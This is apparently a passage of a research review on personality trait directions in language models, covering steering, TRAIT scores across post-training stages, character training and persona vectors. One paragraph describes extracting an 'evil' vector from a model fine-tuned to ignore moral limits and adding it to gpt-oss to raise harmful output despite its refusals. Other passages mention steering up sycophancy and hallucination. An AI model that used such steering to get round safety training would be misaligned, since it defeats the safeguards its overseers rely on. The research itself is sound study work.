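The researchers limited the movement by setting a minimum projection onto the axis. If the minimum is 5, their method adds 3 units along the axis to an activation with a projection of 2 and leaves activations above 5 unchanged. Using this method at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

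### Directions without a human-like arrangement

OLMo-3 has usable trait directions almost from the start of pretraining. However, Hsu and colleagues tested seven base models and found none whose directions were arranged much like human traits, although those in Qwen 14B Instruct were. Both findings can be true, because a direction can be accurate enough for steering but not for measuring angles between directions.

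Suppose two traits have directions with a cosine similarity of .6, and an extraction method recovers each direction with a similarity of only .3. If the errors are unrelated to the directions and to each other, the similarity between the two estimates is

.3 × .3 × .6 = .054

Each estimate keeps 30% of its steering effect, but the relationship between the traits has almost vanished. Small errors shared by some pairs of traits could easily hide what remains.

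Hsu and colleagues' prompts may have caused such errors in base models, because they asked the models to play a person described by questionnaire answers, which is the kind of task that post-training teaches. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote their prompts for base models and kept only the continuations that showed the trait. Hsu and colleagues' task may also have been too hard for their small instruct models, which did no better than the base models.

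Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by having the base version of Gemma 2 27B read responses that the instruct version had written. The main components of the role vectors were then nearly identical in the two versions. This suggests that post-training changed the model's internal directions little, at least for roles and while the model is reading. Post-training could still change which characters the model can play consistently when it writes.

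The same approach could settle whether human trait structure comes from post-training. Researchers could run Qwen 14B Instruct's responses through Qwen 14B Base and recompute the match with the students' data. A rise from .13 to about .66 would mean the base model already had the structure. If the match stayed near zero, post-training probably created it.

### Changes in answers at each stage

The size of the shift is best documented in models' answers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that several later steering studies use, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items on the Big Five and the Dark Triad into 8,000 everyday situations. Each situation has four responses, two typical of people high on the trait and two of people low on it. A model's score is the percentage of high-trait responses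 it chooses.

The researchers compared four pretrained models with five post-trained ones, including GPT-4. They also compared one model at three stages of training: Llama2-7B, Tulu2-7B after supervised fine-tuning, and Tulu2-7B after DPO.

| Trait | Pretrained models | Post-trained models | Change after fine-tuning | Further change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 66.7 | 78.3 | +22.9 | +0.6 |
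| Conscientiousness | 81.7 | 91.0 | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | 46.9 | 32.8 | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | not given | not given | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | 67.8 | 56.3 | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Dark Triad, average | 27.0 | 9.3 | −41.0 | −0.2 |

The table's caption describes the subtraction in the reverse order, but the paper's text confirms that agreeableness rose. The directions agree well with the words base models used when Lu and colleagues steered them toward the assistant.

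Some of the change may come from the model getting better at answering the questions. A model that picks responses at random would score about 50 on every trait. Lee and colleagues report that the Dark Triad scores fell by 81% on average, and a 41-point fall is 81% of a starting score of about 50. Llama2-7B may therefore have been close to guessing before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning taught it to choose sensible responses as well as to be less callous.

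Results conflict most for openness. It fell in both comparisons here, but *The Personality Illusion* reports higher openness in aligned models, along with higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. That study used a questionnaire, where it is flattering to describe oneself as imaginative. In TRAIT, an assistant may choose conventional advice because it is safer, even if it would describe itself as curious.

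DPO had almost no effect in Tulu2, whereas in OLMo-3 it was the stage that weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors. These results come from different measures, but the two models were also trained on different data. Lee and colleagues used a classifier to compare high-trait and low-trait examples in each dataset and found that the DPO data was nearly balanced. In the fine-tuning data, the imbalance had the same sign as the change in score for seven of the eight traits. The sizes didn't match, since openness had by far the largest imbalance and the smallest change in score.

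### Training a new default character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that the content of the data matters more than the training stage, because its first step uses DPO and changes a model's character a great deal. The researchers trained instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, each to have one of 11 characters, such as loving, sarcastic or misaligned. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and DPO trained the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself, which the researchers used to fine-tune it further.

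To measure the result, the researchers gave the model two trait words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge guessed the choice from the model's answer. The researchers turned 25,000 such choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A trait gains points when the model chooses it, and gains more if the rejected trait has a high rating.

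Before character training, the three models preferred different traits, with an average rank correlation of .44. Qwen favored "methodical" and "formal", Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma's highest-rated trait under one wording was "anxious". Ordinary post-training therefore doesn't lead every model to the same character. After all three learned the loving character, the correlation rose to .87. Training also lowered the ratings of opposing traits that the statements hadn't mentioned.

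GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the example answers for training and judged the choices afterwards, which may explain part of this agreement. Maiya and colleagues used a separate classifier to check whether the characters lasted. They inserted an answer from the original model into a conversation and asked the trained model to continue. The classifier still recognized the intended character well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of .86 to .95. With DPO alone, the score was .66 to .84.

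### Traits that models express, suppress or resist

In the most recent broad survey of default traits, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They included all of the Big Five. The gpt-oss model also served as the judge and scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. The researchers sorted the traits into three groups:

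- **Natural:** the unsteered score is at least 70, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the unsteered score is below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the score is below 70 and steering adds little, or the model won't produce the text needed to extract a vector.

Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits and 28 steerable ones. The gpt-oss model had 29 natural traits and 18 steerable ones, so its post-training may have fixed more of its character in place. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering produced the largest gains in traits such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

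The paper doesn't label every Big Five trait, but in Qwen3-8B, agreeableness and conscientiousness appear to be natural, while neuroticism was among the traits that steering raised most. This matches the assistant character in the other studies. Lee and colleagues had also found neuroticism hard to bring out with prompts. Their high-neuroticism prompts scored 72.3, compared with an average of 85.6 for high-trait prompts.

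Zeng and colleagues interpret natural traits as defaults that resist steering, but a trait that scores 95 out of 100 without steering can't gain more than 5 points. They only steered traits upward, so we don't know how easily a natural trait could be reduced. They also had no base models to compare with, which leaves open whether post-training produced the defaults. To support the view that it did, they had a psychologist judge 17 traits of therapists without seeing the results. The psychologist considered seven desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. The match is good, but pretraining on text by competent therapists could also produce it.

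Failing to extract a direction from a model doesn't prove that the model lacks it, as an experiment with an "evil" vector shows. The gpt-oss model refused to write the evil examples that the recipe needs, so the researchers extracted the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to ignore moral limits. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to 62 at the best layer. In some responses, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content, then changed course. Post-training apparently made the model unlikely to move in this direction on its own but left it sensitive to the vector.

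Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of its 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, all made up of steerable traits, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when steered alone. Natural traits weakened less, partly because they don't depend on the added vector.

### Measuring the shift inside the model

Most of these results come from what models write, even when the researchers used internal directions to change it.

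| Study | What it compares | Where it measures the change | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A base model and two stages of post-training | Multiple-choice answers | All five |
| Maiya and colleagues | Instruct models before and after further training | Judged answers | Related trait words |
| Zeng and colleagues | Two post-trained models with and without steering | Judged answers | All five |
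| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Versions of a model during training | Judged answers and angles between directions | None |
| Lu and colleagues | The default assistant and other characters | Projections, and self-descriptions by base models | Related trait words |

None of these studies projects activations from a base model and its post-trained version onto the same five directions. Ma and colleagues developed a way to locate a model's neutral responses between the two ends of a Big Five trait, but they applied it only to instruct models.

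A direct comparison would also have to separate changes in personality from the other effects of training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait, and measured how each copy's average activation at layer 31 shifted on 50 neutral prompts. About half the length of each shift lay along one axis shared by all the traits, so all 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly the same way. After this axis was removed, traits that were opposites in behavior, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = .68).

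If ordinary post-training also has a large shared component, a base model and an assistant will differ along almost any direction that overlaps with it. Researchers could account for this by running the same neutral texts through both models and comparing the shift along the Big Five directions with shifts along directions for unrelated properties, such as formality or sentence length. They could also test a copy of the base model fine-tuned on plain factual answers. If the assistant moved much further toward agreeableness than that copy, the change would be hard to explain as a side effect of learning to answer questions.
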